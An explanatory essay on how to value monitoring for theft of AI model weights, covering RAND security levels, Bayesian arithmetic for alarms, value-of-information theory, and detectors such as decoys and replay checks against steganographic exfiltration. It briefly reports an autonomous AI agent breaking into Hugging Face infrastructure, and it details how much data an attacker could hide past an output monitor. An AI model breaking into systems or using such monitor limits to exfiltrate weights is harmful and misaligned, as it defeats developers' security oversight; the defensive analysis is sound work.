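# The value of detecting AI weight theft when detection can neither confirm nor exclude it

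## What can a developer know about whether its weights were stolen?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A system such as ChatGPT or Claude converts text into numbers and processes them using enormous tables of weights, so a copy of the weights is, for most purposes, a copy of the model. Weight theft means copying them without authorisation. Leading AI companies mostly keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text and receive replies without handling the weights themselves.

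A developer can pay for monitoring that may reveal a theft, such as logs of who opened the weights file, measurements of the data leaving a building, and checks for payloads hidden in the model's answers. This monitoring rarely establishes whether the weights were stolen. It makes theft look more or less probable, and the value of that shift depends on what someone would do in response, such as telling a government, tightening safeguards, changing the pace of development or reassessing a rival's progress. Almost nothing has been published on how to value such a warning, though decision theory, security economics and law provide most of the methods needed.

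### What a thief takes and what stays behind

The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It attributes the appeal of stealing weights mostly to cost. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan by which the tables fit together, and computers to run the model. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

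Weights are also a well-defined target for theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with know-how, which sits in source code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. Weights are a single digital artifact, so a copy either exists outside the developer's control or it doesn't, even when nobody at the company knows which.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, differs from weight theft because the rival never obtains the weights. News coverage sometimes conflates the two. Alper distinguishes them in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models but that few cases of weight theft are publicly known.

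That record is a poor guide to how often theft happens, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and the model keeps serving customers. Any traces come from the act of copying, such as a log entry, a burst of outgoing traffic or an employee's credentials used at an odd hour. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND assumes that this size makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent.

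If the developer doesn't notice the copying, later signs of it depend on what the thief does with the weights. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the copy appeared online, where anybody could find it. A state would probably behave differently. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a government has little to gain from selling public access to a stolen model, since it could not match the original developer's prices, and that publishing the weights would hurt it diplomatically. Either course would also let the developer recognise its model. Banerjee suggests training the model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase, then trying the passphrase on any suspicious model that turns up.

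A thief who keeps the copy private avoids all of this. It can remove the safety training, or use an unreleased model for its own AI research, on machines the developer will never see. NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, noted the same limitation for openly released models, whose use and misuse are harder to monitor than when everyone must go through the developer's API or website. An informant or an intercepted message could still expose a private copy, and if the thief sold copies to other governments (Banerjee mentions prices above $100 million, doubtfully), more people could reveal the theft, but the developer controls none of this. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and it reasons from motive, but it is hard to see what better evidence there could be, since nobody can study a private theft that was never discovered.

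### The attackers that each security level should stop

The prior probability of theft depends on who is trying to steal the weights and how well they are protected. RAND grades a system's protection from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), based on the strongest attacker the system would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
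| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

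RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. So even a developer at SL5 could not rule out theft. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, and its experts disagreed widely about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

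Little is publicly known about which security levels developers have reached. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart co-leads a task force on SL5 and knows the companies, but called this a personal estimate, and it is now more than a year old. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out what the top level should involve, but its publication is not evidence that any data centre meets it.

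If the estimate was roughly right, the defences were least likely to stop states, which are also the attackers most likely to keep a stolen copy private.

### Why absence is harder to prove than theft

A developer can be in one of three positions. It may have shown that theft occurred, for instance by finding its model running on a stranger's server and responding to the passphrase. It may have excluded theft, which would take good evidence that no copy left by any route. Or, like nearly all developers nearly all the time, it may have only a probability that theft occurred, without proof either way.

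One good trace is enough to show theft, but to exclude it, the developer has to account for every route by which the weights could have left. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking, from unpatched software and bribery to a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device, and strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method for detecting weights smuggled out inside the model's ordinary answers. A clean result from that method would not show whether an employee with valid credentials had uploaded the whole file to outside storage.

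A developer that finds no theft this year may still discover one later, because most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted knew of state attacks that mostly never became public. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that a patient thief can also hide within a system's ordinary noise unless the defender adds up weak evidence over many observations.

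Careful victims claim only what their evidence supports. After an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure in July 2026, the model-sharing company Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with its public models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls the company's conclusions "bounded findings". The logs that investigators reviewed showed no bulk extraction from a database, but data could still have left by another path.

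Members of the US Congress have put both kinds of question to AI companies. In the letters that Alper describes, Representative Ro Khanna asked for data on every known attempt to access the weights. In a letter from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), senators asked whether each company believes it can robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers. A company whose weights had been stolen without its knowledge could truthfully tell Khanna that it knew of no theft. The senators' question is harder to evade, because an honest answer has to be a judgement of probability.

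### How an alarm changes the probability

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will steal its weights in a given year. This is its prior probability, the estimate it holds before seeing any results from its detector. The detector has a detection rate of 50%, meaning that it raises an alarm in half of the years with a theft, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it raises an alarm in one out of twenty years without one. All three numbers are illustrative.

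Take 1,000 such years. Theft occurs in 100 of them, and the detector catches 50. In the 900 years without theft it produces 45 false alarms. That makes 95 years with an alarm, 50 of them real, and 905 silent years, 50 of which hide a theft. The probability of theft after the evidence, the posterior probability, follows by division:

- After an alarm: 50 / (50 + 45) = 50 / 95 ≈ 53%
- After a silent year: 50 / (50 + 855) = 50 / 905 ≈ 5.5%

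This is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers. A quicker way to get the same result is to use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if theft occurred than if it did not. For an alarm, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. A prior of 10% means the odds of theft are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 9, or 53%. For silence, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the prior odds to roughly 1 to 17.

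An alarm thus multiplies the odds of theft by ten, while silence cuts them by slightly less than half. An alarm is stronger evidence than silence because the detector rarely raises false alarms but often misses thefts. For a silent year to lower the probability of theft from 10% to 1%, the detector would have to catch about 91% of thefts with the same false-alarm rate. Lowering it to 0.1% would require catching about 99%.

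The passphrase is an extreme case because a positive test is close to conclusive evidence of theft, but the absence of one is very little evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one theft in twenty ends with the stolen model on a public server where the developer can test it, and that the chance of a stranger's model passing the test without any theft is one in a million. A positive test would raise the probability of theft from 10% to above 99.9%. A year without one would lower it only to about 9.5%.

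The detection rate has to cover every route for theft, which is easy to forget when a product performs well in tests. If a monitor watches the routes that account for 60% of the risk and catches five in six thefts on those routes, its overall detection rate is 50%. Even if it caught every theft on those routes, the overall rate would rise only to 60%, and the probability of theft after a year without an alarm would still be about 4.5%. Adding a second detector with the same error rates as the original monitor would lower that probability to 3% if neither raised an alarm, provided that their mistakes were independent. If both detectors miss the same thefts, the lack of an alarm from the second adds very little evidence.

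Several years without an alarm don't show that the weights are safe either. If each year brings a new 10% risk of theft and the detector raises no alarm for five years, the chance that at least one theft occurred is about 25%, compared with 41% if there were no detector.

The developer has to supply the prior itself, and the result leans on it heavily. With the same detector:

| Prior probability | After an alarm | After a silent year |
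|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 81% | 18% |

Two security teams could agree on how accurate a detector is, see the same alarm, and put the probability of theft at 9% and 81% if they started with different estimates of how likely theft was. Counts of past thefts can't settle which team is right because, as RAND warns, counts of discovered attacks systematically understate the number of advanced ones.

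The detection rate is also uncertain. A developer can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary traffic, if it trusts that traffic to be free of theft. Estimating the detection rate requires thefts, and the nearest substitute is to stage them. RAND's SL4, for example, includes automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. But staged thefts only show how well the detector catches the staff who stage them. If it would catch a state only 20% of the time, then for a developer worried about states, an alarm raises the probability of theft to 31%, and a year without an alarm lowers it to 8.6%, barely below the prior.

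The detector can still be useful. Without it, the developer would put the probability of theft at 10% all year. With it, the probability is 53% in about one year out of ten and 5.5% in the rest. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average to 10%, so the developer cannot expect in advance that monitoring will make it more worried or less. Monitoring does let the developer act differently in the two cases, but this helps only if some response has an action threshold (the probability of theft above which it is worth taking) between 5.5% and 53%. The detector doesn't affect decisions about precautions that are already worth taking at 5.5% or would still be rash at 53%.

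## How is the value of an inconclusive warning calculated?

The method for valuing such a detector comes from business statistics. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School asked how much a firm should spend on sampling before it commits itself. They compared the firm's expected earnings if it chose after seeing the sample with its expected earnings if it chose immediately. *Information Value Theory* (1966), by the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard, applied the same comparison to information of any kind. In its example, a construction company bidding for a contract knows neither its own costs nor the lowest rival bid, and a clairvoyant offers to reveal either number for a fee. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as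 knowing the costs, because it lets the company adjust its own bid much more profitably.

In *The Economics of Decision Making*, a Stanford thesis that Howard supervised, Rice (1974) placed data between two extremes: useless data, which leave the decision-maker with the prior, and perfect data, which amount to clairvoyance. A theft detector falls somewhere in between.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts two measures of what information is worth: the gain in expected utility, which Raiffa and Schlaifer used, and Howard's buying price, which is the most a decision-maker should pay for the information. The two measures always rank sources of information in the same order if the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning that a 10% chance of losing $100 million is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. Assuming risk neutrality simplifies the arithmetic and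 is a fair approximation for a company that could absorb the losses, but not for one that a theft might ruin.

### The probability at which a response pays

*The Value of Information in War* illustrates acting under uncertainty with the decision to buy an umbrella. If there is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, going out without an umbrella carries an expected loss of $50, so an umbrella is worth buying at any price below that. Dividing the umbrella's price by the value of the suit gives the chance of heavy rain above which the umbrella is worth buying, which is 5% for a $25 umbrella.

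A response to weight theft works the same way. Suppose responding costs C whether or not anyone took the weights, and averts a loss of B if somebody did. If the probability of theft is p, responding is worth pB − C on average, compared with zero for doing nothing. The developer should therefore respond when p is greater than C/B, the action threshold.

A hypothetical response costs $50 million and averts $250 million in losses if theft has occurred. Its threshold probability of theft is 50/250, or 20%. At the 10% prior used earlier, responding would lose $25 million a year on average, so the developer waits by default.

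B covers only the harm that the response can still prevent. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage whatever the developer did next, B is zero, and a detector has no value as a guide to action. It also has no such value whenever B is smaller than C, because the developer wouldn't respond even if it were certain of the theft.

### What the illustrative detector is worth

The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing an action after seeing the signal, minus the expected payoff of the default action. The default here is to wait, which has a payoff of zero, so the value equals the expected payoff of choosing with the signal.

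Recall the detector with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 1,000 years at a 10% prior it raises 50 real alarms and 45 false ones. An alarm raises the probability of theft to 53%, well above the threshold, so the developer responds every time. Each real alarm saves $200 million after paying for the response, and each false one wastes $50 million. The total is $10 billion saved minus $2.25 billion wasted, or $7.75 billion over 1,000 years, which is $7.75 million a year. In symbols, with d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

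Value = p × d × (B − C) − (1 − p) × f × C

A perfect detector would catch all 100 thefts and never raise a false alarm, which would be worth 0.10 × $200 million, or $20 million a year. This is the value of perfect information, and no detector can be worth more than that for this response. Computing it requires no error rates, so if a vendor wants $30 million a year for a detector that would inform only this response, the developer can decline without testing it.

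The $7.75 million also depends on who the thief is. If the developer worries mainly about states, and the detector would catch only 20% of their thefts, the detector's value falls to $1.75 million.

Higher stakes make the detector more valuable only up to a point. If the response averted $500 million instead of $250 million, the threshold for responding would be 10%, equal to the developer's prior. The developer would be undecided between responding and waiting, and the detector would be worth about $20 million. At $1 billion, the threshold would be 5%. The developer would then respond without a detector, and would still respond after a year without a warning, when the probability is 5.5%. The detector would be worth nothing because it could not change the decision.

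A detector can also lose its value because it is inaccurate. If the response is the original one but the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, the 1,000 years contain 50 real alarms and 270 false ones. The probability of theft after an alarm is then 50/320, or 15.6%, about one and a half times the prior. After silence it is 7.4%. Both probabilities are below 20%, so the developer waits in either case and the detector is worth nothing.

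De Lara and Gossner (2019) proved in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has positive value exactly when it has some chance of making an action that was best under the prior no longer best. They call the range of probabilities in which the default action stays best the confidence set. For this developer, it runs from 0% to 20%, and both results of the noisy detector fall inside it.

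An alarm justifies the response only if it raises the probability of theft from the prior of 10% to above the threshold of 20%. In odds, that is a rise from 1:9 to more than 1:4, so the likelihood ratio (the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate) must exceed 9/4, or 2.25. The original detector has a ratio of 10, which is high enough, but the noisy one has a ratio of 0.50/0.30, or about 1.7, which is too low. With a detection rate of 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 22% for an alarm to justify the response.

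This assumes that the developer is free to ignore an alarm. If company policy or fear of looking negligent forced it to respond to every alarm from the noisy detector, it would save $10 million a year on real thefts but waste $13.5 million on false alarms. That would be a net loss of $3.5 million a year, even if the detector cost nothing.

### When the default is to respond

Now suppose the developer's prior is 30%. That exceeds the threshold, so the developer responds without waiting for evidence. Responding is worth 0.30 × $250 million − $50 million, or $25 million a year. An alarm from the original detector raises the probability to 81%, but the developer would have responded anyway.

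The detector can change the developer's decision only when it gives no warning. The probability of theft then falls to 18.4%, just under the threshold for responding, so the developer does not respond. In 1,000 years, 815 pass without a warning, and skipping the response in all of them saves $40.75 billion. But a theft occurs in 150 of those years, and each time the developer loses $250 million that a response would have prevented, for a total of $37.5 billion. The net saving is $3.25 billion, so the detector is worth $3.25 million a year. Perfect information would be worth $35 million a year.

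A slightly lower detection rate would make the detector worthless. If it caught 44% of thefts instead of 50%, the probability of theft would stay above 20% even without a warning. A developer could hardly know the detection rate precisely enough to tell whether the detector had any value. Anyone who already thinks theft fairly likely needs a detector that seldom misses, because they are deciding whether to stand down.

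### Using a weak alarm to start an inquiry

Before deciding whether to respond or wait, a developer can usually investigate, for example by having staff examine the logs and servers by hand. This option can make an alarm useful even when it is too weak to justify the full response.

With the 10% prior, an alarm from the noisy detector raises the probability of theft to only 15.6%. Suppose that each alarm starts an inquiry that finds signs of theft in 60% of real cases and 5% of false ones, and that its errors are independent of the detector's. Over 1,000 years, the inquiry would on average confirm 30 of the 50 real alarms and wrongly confirm 13.5 of the 270 false ones. The probability of theft after a confirmed alarm is therefore 30/43.5, or about 69%, and the developer responds. Combining the detector with the inquiry is worth $5.3 million a year before the cost of the inquiries. An inquiry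 would take place in 32% of years, so each could cost up to $16.6 million before the arrangement lost money.

The $5.3 million overstates the detector's contribution, because the developer could hold the same inquiry every year without waiting for an alarm. Yearly inquiries would be worth $9.75 million a year before costs. If an inquiry costs less than about $6.5 million, holding one every year is the better plan, and the noisy detector adds nothing. If it costs more than $16.6 million, an inquiry isn't worth holding even after an alarm. Between those two costs, the detector is useful because it saves the developer from investigating every year, but it never adds more than about $2.2 million. This may be a slight underestimate, since investigators probably do better when they know which server and which night to examine.

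Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a large legitimate transfer that sets off the detector might also look suspicious to the people investigating it. If the inquiry wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, the final probability would be 36% and the value would fall to $3.3 million.

A strong alarm can also make an inquiry irrelevant to the decision to respond. After an alarm from the original detector, the probability of theft is 53%. If the inquiry then found nothing, the probability would still be 32%, high enough that the developer should respond anyway. The developer may have other reasons to investigate, such as learning how the thief got in, but it shouldn't wait for the result before responding.

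### When one detector is better for everybody

The original detector is better than the noisy one for any developer, regardless of the developer's prior and available responses. The statistician David Blackwell made this kind of comparison precise in the 1950s. As De Lara and Gossner state it, one source of information is more informative than another if every decision-maker likes it at least as much, whatever their choices and preferences.

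Blackwell showed that this is equivalent to being able to imitate the worse source by adding noise to the better one. Here, suppressing a random 28% of the original detector's alarms and adding alarms in a random 28% of its silent periods gives a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the same as the noisy detector. The original detector's owner can therefore do anything the noisy detector's owner can.

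Many pairs of detectors have no such ordering. For example, a sensitive detector might catch 90% of thefts but raise false alarms in 30% of years without a theft. Adding noise to either this detector or the original would not turn it into the other. With a 10% prior, the sensitive detector is worth $4.5 million and the original $7.75 million. With a 30% prior, where the value comes from silence, the sensitive detector is worth $18.5 million and the original $3.25 million. Which detector is better therefore depends on what the security team would do with the results.

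### Why a little information may be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have no value, even when a larger amount is very valuable. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restated the theorem and tested its assumptions. If the signal improves smoothly as the amount of information increases from zero, and the best decision doesn't jump as soon as there is any information, then the marginal value of information at zero is zero. So if any amount of information has value, there must be a range over which each additional unit is worth more than the last.

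The illustrative response shows a crude version of this. Fix the false-alarm rate at 5% and let the dial be the detection rate. At 5% an alarm is pure noise, since it is equally likely with and without a theft. From there up to 11.25% the detector is still worth nothing, because the likelihood ratio is below 2.25. Beyond that, each extra percentage point adds $200,000 a year:

| Detection rate | Value per year |
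|---|---|
| 5% | $0 |
| 10% | $0 |
| 20% | $1.75m |
| 50% | $7.75m |
| 90% | $15.75m |

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why a small amount of information can be worthless. When there are a limited number of possible actions, each is best over a range of probabilities. If the prior lies inside one of these ranges, information that barely moves it is worthless because it doesn't change the best action. Chade and Schlee note that buyers therefore won't purchase small quantities of information, and that a small change in price can make them go from buying none to buying a lot. Similarly, a developer that spends half as much on monitoring won't necessarily get half the benefit. Several weak monitors may be worth nothing if each has its own alarm, read by a different person, but combining their readings into one stronger alarm could make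 them valuable.

Chade and Schlee also constructed cases in which the theorem fails, and two of them matter here. In one, the decision-maker starts indifferent between the available actions, so the slightest evidence is enough to decide the choice. A developer with a prior of exactly 20% would be in this position. In the other, the signal is rare but conclusive, and the dial controls only how often it appears.

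The passphrase test is nearly a signal of this kind. On the invented figures used earlier, it has a detection rate of 5% and is worth 0.10 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $1 million a year. A monitor with twice the detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 5% is worth nothing. The $1 million figure generously assumes that the response would still avert the full $250 million once the model was running on a public server.

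Whitmeyer argues that whether weak monitoring is worthless depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Suppose the measure is how far the evidence moves the probability on average. Even the first small amount then has positive value if the decision-maker gets the most useful evidence of each quantity, but it is almost always worthless if the decision-maker gets the least useful. Chade and Schlee had shown that rescaling the measure can't remove this problem. Their result is compatible with Whitmeyer's, because Whitmeyer changes which signals are available at each quantity. Applied to theft, Whitmeyer's result favours spending a small budget on rare signs that would raise the probability above 20%, over signs that appear all the time and move it from 10% to 12%.

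Some responses can be scaled up or down. For example, the best number of engineers to have reviewing access logs may rise gradually with the probability of theft. De Lara and Gossner found that in such problems the value of information is roughly proportional to the square of the shift in probability. Weak evidence then has some value, but evidence that shifts the probability half as much is worth only about a quarter as much.

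### Imperfect information as a share of perfect information

The value of perfect information is much easier to calculate, so people tend to calculate it first and then discount it to estimate the value of imperfect information. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) examines how large the discount should be, using the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company expects the well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and can first buy a seismic survey for $2 million. The survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value.

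Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. To a risk-neutral company, the survey is worth $0.84 million, which is 21% of that value and less than half the survey's price. It would need a correlation above 0.7 to pay for itself. Allowing for the company's aversion to risk raises the survey's value to $1.26 million, still less than its price. The survey is therefore not worth buying, even though it costs less than perfect information would be worth. Its correlation of 0.5 also doesn't make it worth half as much as perfect information, although Bickel reports that practitioners and students find that argument compelling.

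In Bickel's model, imperfect information captures the largest share of the value of perfect information when the decision-maker is indifferent between the two actions. The share falls quickly as the preference for one action grows. Bickel suggests the square of the correlation as a reasonable upper limit on this share, and shows that the limit always holds for a risk-neutral decision-maker if one action has at least a 73% chance of turning out better.

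That limit doesn't apply to theft. At a 10% prior, waiting has a 90% chance of turning out better, and the correlation between the original detector's alarms and actual thefts is about 0.46. Squaring that correlation gives 21%, which would cap the detector's value at $4.2 million. Its actual value is $7.75 million, or 39% of the value of perfect information. Bickel assumed a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes and a continuous signal, whereas a theft either happened or it didn't. Bickel also warns against extrapolating to other settings.

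When the question and the alarm are both yes-or-no, a detector's value as a fraction of perfect information is at most its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. The fraction reaches this limit at the action threshold, where responding and waiting are equally good. There, the expected gain from catching every theft equals the expected cost of responding in every year without one, and in the example both are $40 million. The detector's value is the detection rate times that gain, minus the false-alarm rate times that cost. Away from the threshold, the fraction is smaller. The original detector is therefore worth at most 45% of perfect information, and the noisy one at most 20%, whatever the prior and the cost of responding.

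### If nobody can state the prior

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic but object that nobody knows the prior it starts from. If the result depends heavily on that prior, the sceptic might say, giving a precise-looking figure of $7.75 million is worse than giving none.

It does swing. These are the yearly values for the same response, in millions of dollars, with each detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate in brackets:

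| Prior | Default action | Original (50%, 5%) | Noisy (50%, 30%) | Sensitive (90%, 30%) | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | Wait | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | Wait | 7.75 | 0 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 20% | Either | 18 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| 30% | Respond | 3.25 | 0 | 18.5 | 35 |
| 40% | Respond | 0 | 0 | 13 | 30 |

The objection means that we can't know the exact value or say whether the original detector is generally better than the sensitive one. Even the noisy detector is worthless only when the prior is below about 13% or above about 26%.

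Several other conclusions don't require agreement on the prior. The action threshold is C/B, which doesn't depend on the prior. The original detector matches or beats the noisy one in every row, as Blackwell's ordering guarantees. The original detector is worth at most $18 million a year, at a prior of 20%, so a developer with any prior would be wrong to pay $25 million for it, unless it also informed other responses whose value could be added.

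To decide whether to buy a detector, the developer doesn't need an exact prior probability of theft, only whether it falls within a certain range. If the original detector cost $5 million a year, it would be worth buying at any prior between about 7% and 29%. Two executives who put the chance of theft at 8% and 25% should therefore both agree to buy it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three. An executive who put the chance at 1% or 50% should refuse.

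Disagreement about the prior can raise the detector's value. Suppose one team puts the prior at 5% and another at 30%. The first team would value the detector at $2.6 million and the second at $3.25 million. A board that trusted them equally would put the prior at 17.5%, close to the threshold, and would value the detector at about $15.4 million. The detector is worth more to the board because the board is less sure than either team what to do without evidence.

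Instead of averaging, some decision-makers prefer to hold a set of priors and judge each plan by the prior under which it does worst. Whitmeyer finds that well-chosen information still has diminishing returns for them. For a developer whose set runs from 5% to 30%, the worst prior is always 30%, because theft does harm whatever the response. The developer would therefore respond by default and value the original detector at $3.25 million. If it widened the set to include 40%, it would respond whether or not the alarm sounded, so the detector would be worth nothing. Extreme caution about theft can therefore be a reason to skip this kind of monitoring and spend the money on the response.

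## How far can today's detectors shift the probability of theft?

The detector used so far, with its 50% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, is invented. No detection rate for weight theft by a state appears to be public, so a developer can't simply replace those figures with real ones. It can draw on two papers about one kind of detector, and on long experience of false alarms in ordinary computer security. Six kinds of evidence might reveal a theft:

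| Evidence | What an alarm shows | What silence shows | Thefts it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual outbound traffic | More data left than normal, though perhaps not the weights | No large unexplained transfer on the monitored connections | Slow leaks, and copies carried out on a device |
| Access logs | Somebody opened or copied the file, perhaps with good reason | No recorded access looked wrong | Copying that looks like normal work, and unlogged copies |
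| Decoy files | Somebody opened a file that has no legitimate use | Very little | Any theft that doesn't touch the decoy |
| Checks on model outputs | A server sent text that the model probably didn't produce | No fast leak through the model's answers | Every other route |
| A stolen copy in public use | Almost certainly, a copy exists outside | Very little | Private use |
| Intelligence tips | As much as the source is worth | Very little | Thefts that no source knows about |

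### Traffic, logs and decoys

Sending terabytes of weights out all at once would cause a visible jump in traffic. Capping how much each machine may send makes a theft easier to notice, and Anthropic does this, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a paper by Roy Rinberg of Harvard University and colleagues. If a hypothetical server normally sent one gigabyte a day and had a cap of two, sending out a terabyte would take more than a year, and even a week at the cap would stand out.

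Small transfers are harder to judge because so many of them are harmless. Axelsson (2000) explained why this is a problem for intrusion detectors, programs that search computer records for signs of a break-in. The paper's example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

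Now suppose a monitor examines a million outgoing transfers a year and judges 99% of them correctly, and that a theft would involve ten transfers. The monitor would flag about 10,000 harmless transfers every year, plus about ten stolen ones in a year with a theft. The number of harmless transfers it flags varies by around 100 a year through chance alone, so ten extra flags are almost no evidence of theft. Even in a year with a theft, an investigator who picked a flagged transfer at random would have about one chance in a thousand of picking a stolen one.

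For half of the flagged transfers to be part of the theft in a year when one occurs, the monitor could wrongly flag at most one harmless transfer in 100,000. The 5% yearly false-alarm rate used earlier is much stricter, allowing only about one wrong flag per 20 million harmless transfers if a single flag counts as an alarm. In 2000, Axelsson reviewed published tests of intrusion detectors and concluded that at least some types were far from the rates required. The same calculation applies to today's detectors, though the tools have changed a good deal since then.

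Access logs have a milder version of the same problem, since far fewer people open the weights than send data. If an engineer's account copies the whole file at three in the morning, the log records the access but not whether the copy left the company. A phone call to the engineer may resolve the question, so such an alarm is often easy to follow up.

A clean log is reassuring only if nobody has altered it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each log record on several systems. An intruder would then have to break into all of those systems to change a record unnoticed.

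Decoy files look like a copy of the weights, or a password for them, and trigger an alarm when opened. They raise few false alarms because staff have no reason to open them. Suppose one theft in ten involves opening the decoy, and somebody opens it innocently in one year out of 200. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises a 10% prior probability of theft to 69%, while a year without an alarm lowers it only to 9.1%. For the $50 million response priced earlier, the decoy would be worth about $1.8 million a year, and it costs almost nothing to plant.

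### Replaying the model's answers

A developer can't cut off the servers that run a model for customers, because those servers must send text to them. Hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of the data centres that host these servers. An intruder who controlled such a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography.

Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which a random string of n bits stands for the weights. The attacker, who fully controls the server, writes an answer meant to carry the string to a partner outside. A warden sees the answer and either flags it or lets it through. The attacker wins if the answer gets through and the partner recovers the whole string. The warden's rule is secure if it flags no more than a chosen fraction of honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning barely above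 1 in 2ⁿ, the chance of guessing the string.

The warden can check an answer by replaying it. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and using a random number to pick one. All the random numbers come from a starting value called the seed. If the developer records the seed, a separate server can run the same prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and check whether the seed leads to each token the customer received.

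Honest servers don't always pass this check perfectly. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Rinberg's team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of points in the text, the model continued in only one way, and at most of the rest it continued in two. A Llama model on the team's own machines continued in only one way at 99.8% of points.

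The replay therefore scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it, given these small differences. A low-scoring token counts as suspicious if the model ranked it among the most likely tokens, and as dangerous if it did not.

The score also limits how much an attacker can hide. If the warden would accept only one token at a given position, the attacker can send no information there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit, and a choice among four can carry two bits. The sum of these amounts is an upper limit on what any attacker could send without being flagged, whatever the encoding.

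The team tested the method on four openly available models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoided flags could send less than 0.5% of the information they could send without monitoring, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model on servers that send about 1,000 gigabytes a day, the minimum time to steal the weights rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

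The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1%, but its introduction puts it at 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since the charts also plot the rate in per cent. The rate is per token, so one honestly generated token in 10,000 is classed as dangerous. A 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such token, and a busy service would produce these false alarms continually.

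Replaying an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the trusted copy can process the finished text in a single pass. Rinberg's team estimates that replaying is three to five times as efficient for short texts. The developer can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one such answer.

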